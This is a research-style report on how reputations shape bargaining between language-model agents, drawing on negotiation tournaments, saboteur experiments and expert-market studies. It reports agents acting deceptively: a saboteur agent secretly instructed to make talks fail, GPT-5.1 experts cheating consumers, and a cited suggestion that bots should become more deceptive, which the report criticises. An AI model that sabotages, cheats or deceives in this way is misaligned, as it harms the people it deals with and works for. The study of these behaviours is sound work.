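The strongest evidence that toughness pays comes from Yale. On December 5, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that the university was highlighting research on which of five leading models wins when two agents bargain. The report doesn't name the models, but its numbers match those in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which researchers at Yale and Tsinghua released in April, so the two almost certainly describe the same work. The five models date from 2025 and are well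 behind the current ones.

Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. A deal could benefit both sides in only 400 of them. The seller posted a price, and the two then negotiated in turns for up to ten rounds. All the models had the same instructions, including advice to open aggressively, so the differences came from how each model carried them out.

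The table covers the 400 listings where a deal made sense. "Per negotiation" is the share of the surplus in completed deals multiplied by the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Seller's share in deals | Seller's share per negotiation | Buyer's share in deals | Buyer's share per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.0% | 73.6% | 47.2% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 66.6% | 44.9% | 43.4% |
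| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 54.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 54.7% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | 45.7% | 35.1% | 33.1% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and closed the most deals, 95.6% as a seller and 98.0% as a buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. Although it gave ground fastest and stopped soonest, it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals, 86.4%.

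These are associations across only five models. o3 reasons at length before it acts, so it may have done well because it judged its counterparties better, and a weaker model that copied o3's opening offers might lose deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly illustrates this risk, since it conceded slowly as a seller and took a large share but had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers.

Some of o3's success came directly at other models' expense. In the 200 listings where no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. A record that counted only completed deals would count each of these sales in o3's favor.

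The agents in this tournament could look up past prices for an item but had no record of their counterparty, and buyers could not go to another seller. The results can therefore be used to estimate how much business an aggressive seller would have to lose to its reputation before a fairer one earned more. As a seller, DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly and averaged 45.7% per negotiation, against 73.6% for o3. If both started with the same number of customers and later negotiations went the same way, o3 would have to lose about 38% of its invitations before DeepSeek-V3 earned more. A seller that took exactly half the surplus and closed every deal would overtake o3 once o3 had lost 32%.

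### When the record gives the bluff away

A record could also hurt o3 even if every buyer stayed, because its approach works best on buyers who don't know how much it will concede. In each round, it gave up an average of 55% of the remaining distance between its price and its limit. If the seller of the machine, with a limit of 60, used the same pattern, it would open at about 182 and then ask for 115, 85 and 71. A buyer with a log of the seller's earlier negotiations would recognise the pattern and wait for the fourth price. The buyer could also estimate the seller's limit from the shrinking steps.

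That is the opposite of the toughness in the Abreu-Gul model, where a reputation is valuable because the agent never concedes. A single concession proves that the agent is ordinary, so a reputation for never going below 84 ends with the first recorded sale at 83. A score for fair dealing can survive a few bad reports because they only lower the average.

Keeping such a reputation therefore means turning down profitable deals. Suppose most buyers could pay 84 but some can pay only 70. A flexible seller charges most buyers 80 and the poorer ones 70, gaining 20 or 10. A seller known to be immovable gains 24 from most buyers and nothing from the poorer ones, so it earns more than the flexible seller only if fewer than two in seven buyers are poorer. If the record shows final prices but hides discounts, the seller could sell to both groups and still appear immovable. But buyers would also have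 less reason to believe that it is, because final prices alone don't show that it ever refused an offer.

Whether buyers can go elsewhere matters even more. A factory tied to one supplier avoids a costly standoff by paying the price at once. A customer who can easily buy the same machine elsewhere for 80 has a reason not to start negotiating with a seller that has proved it will never lower its price. Even counterparties who do negotiate may become guarded, as they did in Tinsley's experiment when they faced people with a reputation for hard bargaining.

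In the earlier example, a record of toughness raised the seller's expected gain from 16 to 22 in a dispute with a buyer who also demanded 60%. If buyers would have settled at 80 without a dispute, the seller could have gained 20 without that record. The record then adds only 2 per buyer, and this advantage disappears if it drives away more than one buyer in eleven.

A buyer's reputation for refusing bad prices holds up better when the seller can leave. A seller content with 80 loses nothing by dealing with a buyer who always rejects 95, and can learn from the buyer's record which price to offer. The buyer will struggle to get a deal only if every seller it can reach wants 95 and has easier customers to choose from.

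## How counterparties refuse or guard against agents known as aggressive

A buyer's agent that finds that a seller has a record of high prices and slow concessions can refuse to negotiate with it. It can also bargain defensively by withholding information, opening with an extreme offer or demanding guarantees. Or it can retaliate by being just as aggressive. Some of these responses hurt the buyer as well as the seller.

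### What each response protects against

A buyer loses little by refusing an aggressive seller when another seller is available. In *Formalizing Legal Reputation Markets*, an essay about lawyers, Davies says a main benefit of reputations is that they let negotiators identify competitive counterparts in advance and avoid them. Well-regarded negotiators find willing partners more easily, according to Glick and Croson's *Reputations in negotiation* (2001), as cited in Anderson and Shirako's *The Origins of Reputation* (2007).

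A buyer can defend against a seller's extreme opening offer by making an extreme offer of its own. If the seller opens at 130 and the two sides usually settle midway between their first offers, a buyer that opens at 50 can expect to pay 90. To pay 80, it has to open at 30. But if the seller has become less aggressive and opens at 110, an offer of 30 may convince it that no deal is possible.

Guarantees work best against lies and broken promises. A buyer might ask for a deposit, an inspection period or a penalty for late delivery, though these take effort to arrange. Davies cites the legal scholar Scott Peppet, who observes that lawyers who don't know each other can waste a lot of time and money checking each other's claims and drafting contracts that hedge against exploitation. Davies suggests that the lawyers on both sides could instead put up their own money, which they would get back with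 interest if the contract ended successfully.

None of this helps against a hard bargainer that charges 95 and delivers what it promised. A promise to refund the difference if the seller later charges anyone less would help a little by stopping the seller from singling out one buyer for a high price, but it wouldn't help if every buyer paid 95.

### Why keeping quiet costs both sides

Withholding information is probably the most damaging defence, because it prevents the trades that increase a deal's total value. In the earlier contract over delivery and warranty, agents that reveal what each term is worth to them can agree on a deal worth 70 to the buyer and 28 to the seller. If they hide this and meet halfway on both terms, the buyer gets 42 and the seller 21.

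The buyer may still be right to keep quiet. A seller that learns how badly the buyer needs fast delivery could demand a rush fee of 60, leaving the buyer 10 and taking 88 for itself. If *p* is the chance that the seller will do this, the buyer earns 70 − 60*p* on average by revealing its priorities, compared with 42 by keeping quiet. The buyer should keep quiet if *p* is more than about 47%.

A record that raises the buyer's estimate from 30% to 60% reduces the joint gain by 35, whether or not the seller deserves that record. The seller loses 7 if it never intended to charge the fee, and 67 if it did, because then it never finds out how much the buyer would have paid.

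Davies argues that it may be rational to stay guarded even with a counterpart one is fairly confident about, because exploitation can do so much harm. In the example, if keeping quiet cost the buyer only 10 instead of 28, a one-in-six chance of the rush fee would be enough to keep it quiet.

### What a reputation for claiming value did to experts

In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) tested how an aggressive reputation affects negotiations between people. They randomly paired relative novices with more experienced negotiators to bargain by email, and told half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert in distributive negotiation, which they described as the art of claiming value. The reputation was fictitious, so the researchers could separate its effects from those of the experts' past conduct.

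Novices who had heard about the reputation viewed their counterparts' intentions more negatively. They used more distributive tactics, which aim at a larger share, and fewer integrative ones, which look for terms that suit both sides. Joint gains were lower than in the control group. Experts in the control group used their experience to get more value for themselves, but experts with the reputation did not.

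In the Abreu-Gul model, the other side can only yield or wait. But when a deal has several terms, a wary counterpart can also keep its priorities to itself, which leaves even a skilled negotiator with less to claim.

The suspicion can also reinforce itself. The Program on Negotiation's *Why First Impressions Matter in Negotiation* describes research in which people randomly labelled as competitive were met with suspicion and responded by acting tough and sharing less. A record of those talks would seem to confirm the label.

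Tinsley and O'Connor later compared tough, cooperative and unknown reputations, again assigned at random. According to the Program on Negotiation, negotiators with a tough reputation did worse than unknown ones, and those with a cooperative reputation did better than both. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that in similar research both sides did better even if only one had a cooperative reputation, and that counterparts did not exploit that side's cooperativeness.

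An agent's track record contains much more information than a one-line label, and the participants in the 2002 experiment couldn't choose a different partner. The label described both skill and style, so the novices may have been cautious partly because they were facing an expert.

INSEAD Knowledge describes a survey in which more than 700 lawyers in Chicago and Milwaukee rated their peers. They considered 72% of the "true problem-solving" lawyers effective and 75% of the "unethical adversarial" ones ineffective. These ratings are opinions, not measures of results, and lawyers may be reluctant to call someone who beat them unfairly effective.

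### How toughness affects the next negotiation

Retaliation doesn't always reach the party that provoked it. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied how a single encounter changes the instructions people would give their own agents. In one experiment, 190 people rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to authorise each of 17 tactics. Each then spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they thought was another participant's agent, and rated the tactics again.

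The opponent was really one of four bots. Two were tough, and opened by demanding nearly everything, then conceded in steps. The other two kept proposing fair splits. One bot of each kind was polite and the other rude, but none lied or hid information when asked.

In that one negotiation, the tough bots earned an average of 36.6 points, compared with 32.0 for the fair ones, and their opponents earned 24.7 instead of 30.0. The bot's behavior also seems to have affected how willing people were to use deception next. The researchers combined the ratings for misrepresentation, withholding information and manipulative displays of negative emotion into one measure of deception. Average approval of these tactics rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after a tough bot and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after a fair one.

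People's willingness to deceive fell after they dealt with a fair bot and rose after a tough one. The fall was statistically significant, as was the difference between the two changes, but the rise was not significant by itself. The evidence that fair treatment makes people less willing to deceive is therefore stronger than the evidence that tough treatment makes them more willing. Rudeness had no reliable effect.

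People were rating how their agent should bargain with others in general, so a later counterparty with a spotless record could have suffered because of the tough bot's behaviour. A good track record might protect that counterparty by giving people a reason to suspect only the agents that deserve it. However, the participants only stated their intentions, and the experiment did not test whether their agents deceived anyone.

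Young (2020), summarizing research for the British Psychological Society in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics when a bot does the negotiating*, takes it to suggest that bots should become more deceptive when they meet a tough negotiator, because their users would want that. This rule would be risky in a market with records, because the tough bots told no lies and an agent that lied in response would end up with a worse record than theirs. Cramton and Dees, in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, call such conduct "morally defensive", since people who suspect others of bad ethics feel entitled to protect themselves, and blame it for much of the deception in negotiation.

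### An agent that retaliates by formula

Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built a negotiating agent on the language model GPT-4o that follows tit-for-tat. On each turn, it checks whether its partner's latest offer is greedier or more generous than the one before. It then searches for offers that maximise

own points + (1 − λ) × partner's points

subject to a cap on its own points. The agent sets λ itself. It averaged about 0.9 when the partner had become greedier, 0.5 when the partner hadn't moved and 0.3 when the partner had become more generous. In other words, a point for a greedy partner counted for a tenth of one of its own, and a point for a generous partner counted for seven-tenths.

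In the machine example, the formula leads to retaliation that wastes value. Delivering a week sooner costs the seller 2 and is worth 10 to the buyer. The formula counts that benefit as only 1 if the buyer has been greedy, so the seller won't speed up delivery, but as 7 if the buyer has been generous, so the seller will. ASTRA's choices also depend on how likely the partner is to accept each offer.

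The ASTRA agent walks away if its partner makes no concession for three turns in a row, or keeps offering less than ASTRA's best alternative after a warning. In simulations of 100 negotiations with each kind of partner, it left 16% of talks with ordinary partners and 85% with partners told to be greedy. Counting the failed talks, greedy partners averaged 6.7 points, about half of what ordinary ones got. ASTRA also did worse against greedy partners, averaging 7.9 points compared with 21.2 against ordinary ones.

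ASTRA walked out on 35% of its talks with partners instructed to be fair. These partners often stuck to the deal they considered fair, which ASTRA's rule treated as a refusal to concede. In the deals it did complete with them, ASTRA averaged 25.2 points and they averaged 13.9. ASTRA responds to offers in the current negotiation and doesn't use a record of earlier ones. But if a marketplace counted each of its walkouts as a complaint against the partner, some fair agents would soon look obstinate.

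### How closely reputations follow conduct

Refusing or guarding against an agent makes sense only if its reputation reflects how it has behaved. Among people, reputation can be only loosely related to behavior. Anderson and Shirako followed 80 business students through four negotiations each, with partners assigned at random. After each negotiation, students rated how cooperatively their counterpart had behaved. At the end of the course, they named the classmates they considered most trustworthy or sympathetic, or those they would most want on their side.

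The correlation between a student's average rating and the number of classmates who named them was 0.29, so conduct accounted for only about 8% of the variation in reputation. Ratings from any single negotiation did not predict reputation significantly, partly because students' behaviour varied so much from week to week. The share of the value that a student captured was unrelated to their reputation (a correlation of −0.04), even though the whole class could see the results on a whiteboard.

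In another class of 39, Anderson and Shirako measured how well known each student was at the start. Cooperative or selfish behaviour strongly affected the reputations of well-known students, but hardly affected those of students whom few classmates knew. Being well known was therefore risky, because it made both good and bad reputations more likely.

Anderson and Shirako attribute the weak link between negotiators' behavior and their reputations largely to people's limited attention and memory, which should be less of a problem for software. A marketplace that logs every offer has a record of little-known sellers too. But if scores depend on voluntary ratings, and counterparties only rate agents they have heard of, a little-known agent could still bargain aggressively for a long time without consequences. The weak results for single negotiations are also a reason not to exclude an agent over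 one bad report.

### Excluding agents that have to bargain hard

Even an accurate record of hard bargaining can mislead counterparties about the reasons for it. A seller with a firm offer of 90 from a dealer has no reason to accept less, but it looks the same in a record of prices as a greedy seller whose best alternative is 60.

Buyers have the same problem. A school with only 65 to spend has to reject any higher price. If most sellers ask for about 80, nearly all of its talks will fail, and sellers may decide that its agent isn't bargaining in good faith. A seller willing to accept 60 would then miss a gain of up to 5 by screening out the school, and the school might not get a machine at all.

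Wrongful exclusions can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sellers are aggressive without good reason. A filter based on prices and failed talks catches 80% of them, but it also flags 15% of the other 900, mostly because they have strong alternatives or high costs. It would exclude 80 sellers correctly and 135 wrongly, so about 63% of its exclusions would be mistakes. Language-model agents can make this error too. In the experiment by Sarker and colleagues with a hidden saboteur, they also came to distrust honest hard bargainers.

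Filtering still has benefits. Project Deal suggests that many principals can't tell when their agent has made a poor deal, so they may need protection in advance. Filtering can also encourage the remaining parties to share more information. In the earlier example, if a filter halved the buyer's chance of meeting a seller that charges the rush fee, from 60% to 30%, the buyer would reveal its priorities and each deal would create 35 more in value. Davies adds that negotiators have more reason to cooperate when their reputations are easy to look up.

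The objections are strongest when the filter applies to a whole marketplace. A banned seller can't deal with other buyers there and improve its record, as it could if only one buyer had refused it. Buyers also lose a competitor that might have kept other sellers' prices down. A ban is particularly hard on principals with little money and few alternatives.

Excluding agents that have lied or obstructed talks is much easier to defend than excluding those that charge a lot. An agent may refuse offers repeatedly because its budget is tight, but that doesn't explain inventing a rival offer. If a seller is only expensive, a buyer can compare prices and keep the option to leave.

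### When everyone refuses everyone

A market in which agents refuse too readily can stop working. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues simulated 30 players over 150 rounds. In each round, a player could offer a game to its favourite partner and turn down anyone it found intolerable. Two cooperators got 3 each, and two defectors got 1 each. A player that defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. After each tournament, the more successful players left more offspring.

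Every player began by expecting a payoff of 3 from each of the others. After a game, its new expectation of that opponent was 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the payoff it had just received. It refused to play anyone from whom it expected less than 1.6. A cooperator that met a defector lowered its expectation to 2.1 and was still willing to play that opponent again. A second defection lowered the expectation to 1.47, and the cooperator then refused. Under these rules, most populations came to consist of players that cooperated either from the start or after one defection, and they did better on average than populations whose players met at random.

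The results changed when players gave the latest game a weight of 0.6. A single defection then lowered a cooperator's expected payoff from that partner to 1.2, so the cooperator immediately refused to play with it again. Many populations still learned to cooperate, but in others every player ended up isolated, neither making nor accepting offers. Isolated players got 1.6 per round, about half the payoff from cooperation. Isolation also appeared when players required a higher expected payoff to accept a partner, or when being refused or isolated reduced their payoffs only slightly.

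A shortage of cooperators at the start seems to have caused the isolation. A lone cooperator surrounded by defectors did badly and died out before it could meet another cooperator. Ashlock and colleagues retested two of the settings where isolation had occurred, doubling the population to 60 and allowing more rounds, and no population became isolated. Agents in larger markets may therefore be able to set stricter standards without becoming isolated.

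Strictness can also hurt the group even when each player is tempted to be strict. When Ashlock and colleagues let tolerance rules evolve, players typically came to refuse anyone who had defected even once against a cooperator. Average payoffs were lower than with the fixed tolerance rules, though still higher than with random partners.

These players knew only what had happened in their own games. With a shared record, one bad report could turn every counterparty against an agent at once, so isolation might spread faster. But asking for a high price differs from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer can still gain from the deal.

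### Making refusal less damaging

One fix is to record why an agent bargained hard. Before talks begin, the school's agent could deposit its sealed limit of 65 with the marketplace. If it then refuses to pay 80, the marketplace can confirm that the refusal fit that limit. A greedy buyer could falsely claim the same limit, so the marketplace would sometimes need stronger evidence, such as an approved budget or a dealer's written offer. The agent's principal would have to trust the marketplace with that information.

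Another option is to judge an agent's conduct instead of the share it takes. Counterparties can check a log for false claims, offers withdrawn after the other side had accepted them, and refusals to sign agreed terms. People already seem to make this distinction. Across the three studies by Mell and colleagues, average approval was 5.0 to 5.2 out of 7 for tough bargaining but only 3.5 to 3.8 for misrepresentation. In the lawyers' survey, "ethical adversarial" negotiators likewise formed a separate group from unethical ones. However, an honest seller could take 90% of every surplus and keep a perfect score, so buyers would also need to see its usual prices.

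Scores should also be able to recover. Under the beta system, a seller with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones has a score of 0.25. If buyers require at least 0.7, the seller needs 18 good reports in a row to qualify again, or 11 with a forgetting factor of 0.9. It can't earn those reports if nobody will deal with it. The marketplace could allow it small trial sales, and the seller could put up a deposit for each one so that buyers don't bear all the risk.

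## Whether language-model agents act on a counterparty's record

To refuse or guard against an aggressive seller, a buyer's agent has to read the seller's record correctly and then act on it. In the most detailed experiment so far, language-model agents usually identified whom to distrust but often failed to adjust how they negotiated.

### Twenty negotiations with a saboteur

That experiment is TASMAN, the study by Sarker and colleagues in which one of five agents secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same five parties negotiated 20 times in a row, over a different project each time. Each negotiation lasted up to 15 rounds. In each round, one party proposed a complete deal and the other four voted, and two rejections defeated it. Every negotiation had at least seven deals that all four honest parties could accept, and they could pass any of them without the saboteur's vote.

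After each game, the agents forgot the conversation and kept only a score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. These scores served as a track record, but no agent saw another's scores.

The researchers compared three ways of setting the scores:

- In the beta version, the model counted good and bad events in the transcript, and ordinary code applied the beta formula. It was a good event if a party accepted an offer that met the conditions it had stated. It was a bad one if a party demanded an option, got it and then raised a new objection without explanation. Firmness and refusals didn't count against anyone by themselves.
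- In the rubric version, the model scored each party on five measures. These were how often its rejection helped to defeat a deal by a single vote, how little support its own proposals got, how often it rejected deals that at most one other voter rejected, how often its own proposals failed by a single vote, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
- In the free-form version, the model chose its own criteria.

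Most of the results come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The others either agreed almost every time without any scores or often accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away.

An agent counted as detecting the saboteur if it scored the saboteur lower than everyone else. In games with two hard bargainers and two ordinary agents, agents using each of the three methods did so in at least 82.5% of cases by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, the beta version was the most consistent, with detection rates of about 90% to 95% for both Gemini and Grok. The free-form version reached 98% with Gemini but only 75% to 89% with Grok. Detection rates with the rubric were about 75% for Gemini and 96% for Grok.

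Detection also depended on the saboteur's model. In free-form runs where agents also had advice on using their scores, they detected a Gemini saboteur in 97% to 99% of cases and a Grok saboteur in 89% to 96%. These ranges cover both groups that ran entirely on one model and groups whose saboteur ran on the other.

### Scores with and without advice

Some agents saw only their scores and an explanation of what high and low scores meant. Others also got advice on how to use the scores. They were told that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and that waiting for a party that kept blocking agreement might be worse than settling without it.

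The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal. The last two rows use free-form scores, and each figure covers 200 games.

| What the honest agents had | Grok, one hard bargainer | Grok, two | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 47.0 |
| Advice, every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Advice, random scores | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 |
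| Real scores, no advice | 45.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 47.0 |
| Real scores and advice | 68.5 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 47.0 |

Scores without advice never produced a statistically significant rise in agreement, whichever method generated them. With advice, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 points, depending on the method and the mix of agents. In the best free-form case, the honest parties' average gain over their best alternatives also rose by 45%. Gemini's agreement rate rose by at most 16 points with advice, and the change was not significant when there were two hard bargainers.

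The rows with fixed and random scores test whether the advice would have worked by itself, and it mostly didn't. When every score was 0.5, agreement fell by about 5 points in three of the four columns. Random scores produced no significant change. Real scores with the same advice did better than random ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 19 points.

Still, the scores may not account for all of Grok's 23-point gain. Agreement was 10 points higher with random scores than with none, which may be due to chance or to the advice. Accurate scores added the other 13. The advice was also close to a solution for this game, since it told agents to count the votes they could win and give up on a party that would never agree, and a marketplace can't write advice that specific for every negotiation.

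### The trust-agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of the scores the trust-agreement gap. For a given model and a given set of scores, it is

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with those scores − agreement rate it does reach

The "highest" rate is the best agreement rate that any instruction about how to use the scores could produce. Nobody can try every instruction, so the researchers measured a minimum for the gap between that rate and the actual one. They took the scores that Grok's agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had received advice. With one hard bargainer and beta scores, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Better use of the same scores would have prevented at least 47% of the failures to agree. For rubric and free-form scores, the gap was at least 28 and 16.5 points, respectively.

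With two hard bargainers, the gap was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. The advice made almost no difference for Gemini. This doesn't show that Gemini was using its scores well, because another instruction might have helped.

In a typical failure, an honest party proposed a deal that beat every honest party's best alternative. The saboteur rejected it, and so did a hard bargainer hoping for something better. The deal could have survived one rejection, so the hard bargainer's vote defeated it. In games with two hard bargainers, such near misses occurred in about 90% of Gemini's failures with scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. In its private reasoning, the hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed that its own vote was decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

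A buyer would make a similar mistake if it held out for 80 after learning from the record that its only available seller never goes below 84.

The scores made agents more likely to discuss the proposer's credibility when voting. Without scores, they discussed it in about 2% of votes. With scores, Grok discussed it in at least 91% of its votes and Gemini in 20% to 63%. Proposers also designed more proposals to pass without the distrusted party's vote: at most 13% without scores, 19% to 37% with scores, and 41% to 52% with both scores and advice.

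Gemini looked at the score and then disregarded it in 74% to 94% of its decisive refusals, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. This helps explain why Gemini gained less even though its free-form judgments were more accurate.

A further test supports the same conclusion. Grok's agents detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often when they started out distrusting everyone, with trust scores of 0.1, than when they started at 0.9, but the number of deals hardly changed.

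### Honest hard bargainers under suspicion

Agents' trust scores affected their decisions. Of the offers that beat their own best alternative, agents accepted 46% to 58% from proposers they trusted and 19% to 42% from those they distrusted. Each refusal of such an offer gave up a deal that was better for the agent than no deal, and refusing made sense only if a better one was still likely. Trust never led an agent to accept a deal worse than its alternative.

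In most conditions the agents mainly distrusted the saboteur, who accounted for 69% to 100% of votes on distrusted proposers' offers. The exception was Gemini with the rubric, where the saboteur accounted for only 27% to 30% of such votes and most of the others were against honest hard bargainers.

The rubric makes this mistake easy because an honest hard bargainer also rejects many deals and makes proposals that fail. Suppose the agent weights the five measures equally. An honest hard bargainer scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for obstruction, an average of 0.38. A saboteur careful to look cooperative scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.46. The agent subtracts the average from 1, then adds 30% of the result to 70% of the old trust score. After one game, the hard bargainer has a trust score of 0.54 and the saboteur 0.51. A slight misjudgment on any measure could reverse the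 order. Grok used the same rubric and rarely got the order wrong, so the result also depends on how the model reads the transcript.

The beta version avoided much of this by telling the model not to count firmness as bad conduct. However, agents reported many good events for honest parties and few bad ones for the saboteur, so honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80 while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. That gap is enough to rank the saboteur last among parties with long records, but a score near 0.5 could also belong to an honest agent that has just joined the marketplace.

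An agent's score also depends on who rates it. With free-form scores and advice, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur 0.56 on average, while its ordinary agents gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often took steady refusal as a sign that a party was predictable and reliable, while ordinary agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate. If a marketplace pooled ratings like these, an obstinate agent that dealt mainly with other hard bargainers would look better than it should.

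Nobody in TASMAN could drop the saboteur or invite someone else, so the study shows whether agents accept offers from parties they distrust, but not whom they would choose to negotiate with.

### Customers who kept buying from dishonest experts

In a study of markets for expert services, agents could choose whom to deal with but made little use of that choice to punish cheats. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market like car repair, where only the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car.

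Each market had four experts and four consumers, who met for 16 rounds. In each round, each consumer had either a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only minor problems. An expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A consumer whose problem was solved received 10, minus the price. Consumers saw every expert's prices, then either picked an expert or stayed out and received 1.6. An expert could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a serious problem, or by charging the high price for the cheap treatment.

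In half of the markets, the experts kept their names, so a consumer could remember which ones had let it down, while in the other half the names changed every round. Each consumer knew only about its own experiences with an expert, not those of other consumers.

Experts told to maximise their own payoff gave the cheap treatment for every serious problem, whether or not consumers could recognise them. Experts with no stated objective did so for 99.8% of serious problems when they were anonymous and 86.7% when they were recognisable. Consumers held off at first but started buying once prices fell, and most were buying from about the fourth round. Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers looked mainly at price and did not discipline the experts.

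Buying was often a mistake. If an expert never fixes serious problems, a consumer's expected payoff from buying is 5 minus the price, which is better than staying out only if the price is below 3.4. When self-interested experts were recognisable, consumers paid 4.1 on average. Over 16 rounds the four consumers earned about $55 in total, but they would have earned $102 by staying out.

When consumers could recognise experts, their income was much lower if the experts were instructed to be self-interested ($55 against $160), but higher if the experts had no stated objective ($184 against $103). These figures call for some caution because, if half of the problems were serious, the reported prices and cheating rates imply that a consumer facing recognisable experts with no objective earned about 1.1 per round, but the reported average is 2.9. An uneven mix of serious and minor problems between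 the conditions could account for part of the reversal.

People had played the same game in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. When customers could recognise sellers, the proportion of serious problems that got the cheap treatment fell from 73% to 64%, and overcharging fell from 79% to 62%. Human customers also spread their business more widely than the agents did. A human seller with any customers in a round had 1.5 of the four on average, while a GPT-5.1 seller with no stated objective had about three. The agents usually paid less than people did.

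The study doesn't measure what consumers believed about each expert, so it is unclear whether they recognised the cheats and bought anyway or never worked out who was cheating. They also had few good alternatives, because all the experts in a market had the same instructions and a consumer who left one cheat would probably have found another. Experts told to care only about fairness hardly ever left a serious problem untreated, but they worked in separate markets, so they never competed with dishonest ones.

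Because the consumers focus on price, a seller known in bargaining for charging 95 would probably lose such customers quickly, at least if they could see a rival's price of 80. But a seller that charged 75 and delivered a faulty machine might keep them.

### Public gossip and cooperation

Shared judgments had a much larger effect in a simpler game. Zhu and colleagues tested their theory of helping among strangers, discussed earlier, on nine agents over 36 rounds. In each round, helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read all the messages before deciding whether to help.

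The table shows how often donors helped. In the first two columns, the agents believed the game would go on indefinitely. In the last column, they knew when it would end, which in theory rules out helping.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
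| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. It helped when a good reputation could bring later rewards, and refused when it couldn't or when the researchers made future rewards count for very little. GPT-4o mini helped almost every time even when future rewards counted for very little, so its 99% result is weak evidence that it was responding to reputations. The results for Qwen3 and Gemini Flash-Lite varied widely across only five runs.

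Agents may cooperate often because they are generous to everyone, so a high cooperation rate doesn't prove that they told good counterparties from bad ones. A better test added a greedy agent that never helped anyone and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another test, two agents never helped anyone, praised each other, and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two liars.

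ALIGN also included a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller chose high quality, which cost 1 more, or low quality. Without seeing the quality, the buyer ordered a customised product for 3 or a standard one for 1, or refused to buy. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, public reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised orders from 8% to 95%. Sellers' average profit rose from 1.06 to 1.91 per round.

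With Kimi-K2, good conduct earned sellers much less. Reviews raised the rate of high quality from 26% to 99%, but buyers trusted sellers enough to order the customised product only 38% of the time. A high-quality seller makes 2 on a customised order and nothing on a standard one, so these sellers averaged 0.76, compared with 1.05 without reviews, though that difference could be chance.

According to the description of this market, buyers select a seller, but the agents' instructions pair each buyer with one seller per round. A buyer could therefore refuse a seller with bad reviews but couldn't choose a better one instead. Prices were also fixed, so there was no bargaining.

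### Cutting ties with bad partners

RepuNet, presented in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to partner choice because agents decide whom to stay connected to, and these connections affect whom they meet later. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of the other party and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It can also pass on gossip before deciding whether to keep the connection. An agent that hears bad gossip about an existing partner can cut that partner off, but gossip about a stranger isn't enough to form a new connection.

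The language models make all these decisions without a formula. Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet on the prisoner's dilemma, on a task where agents could volunteer to share a resource, and on an investment game where one party has to trust another to return part of the proceeds. Cooperation collapsed in all three without RepuNet but persisted with it. Cooperative agents formed tight groups that shut out agents who exploited others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation.

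Language models can act on a reputation by leaving a bad partner. However, the agents passed on good news more readily than bad, so a record would be slow to expose an aggressive dealer. Zhu and colleagues point out that this work included some altruistic agents from the start, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than among purely self-interested ones. Exploiting a partner in these games is also closer to failing to deliver than to asking for a high price.

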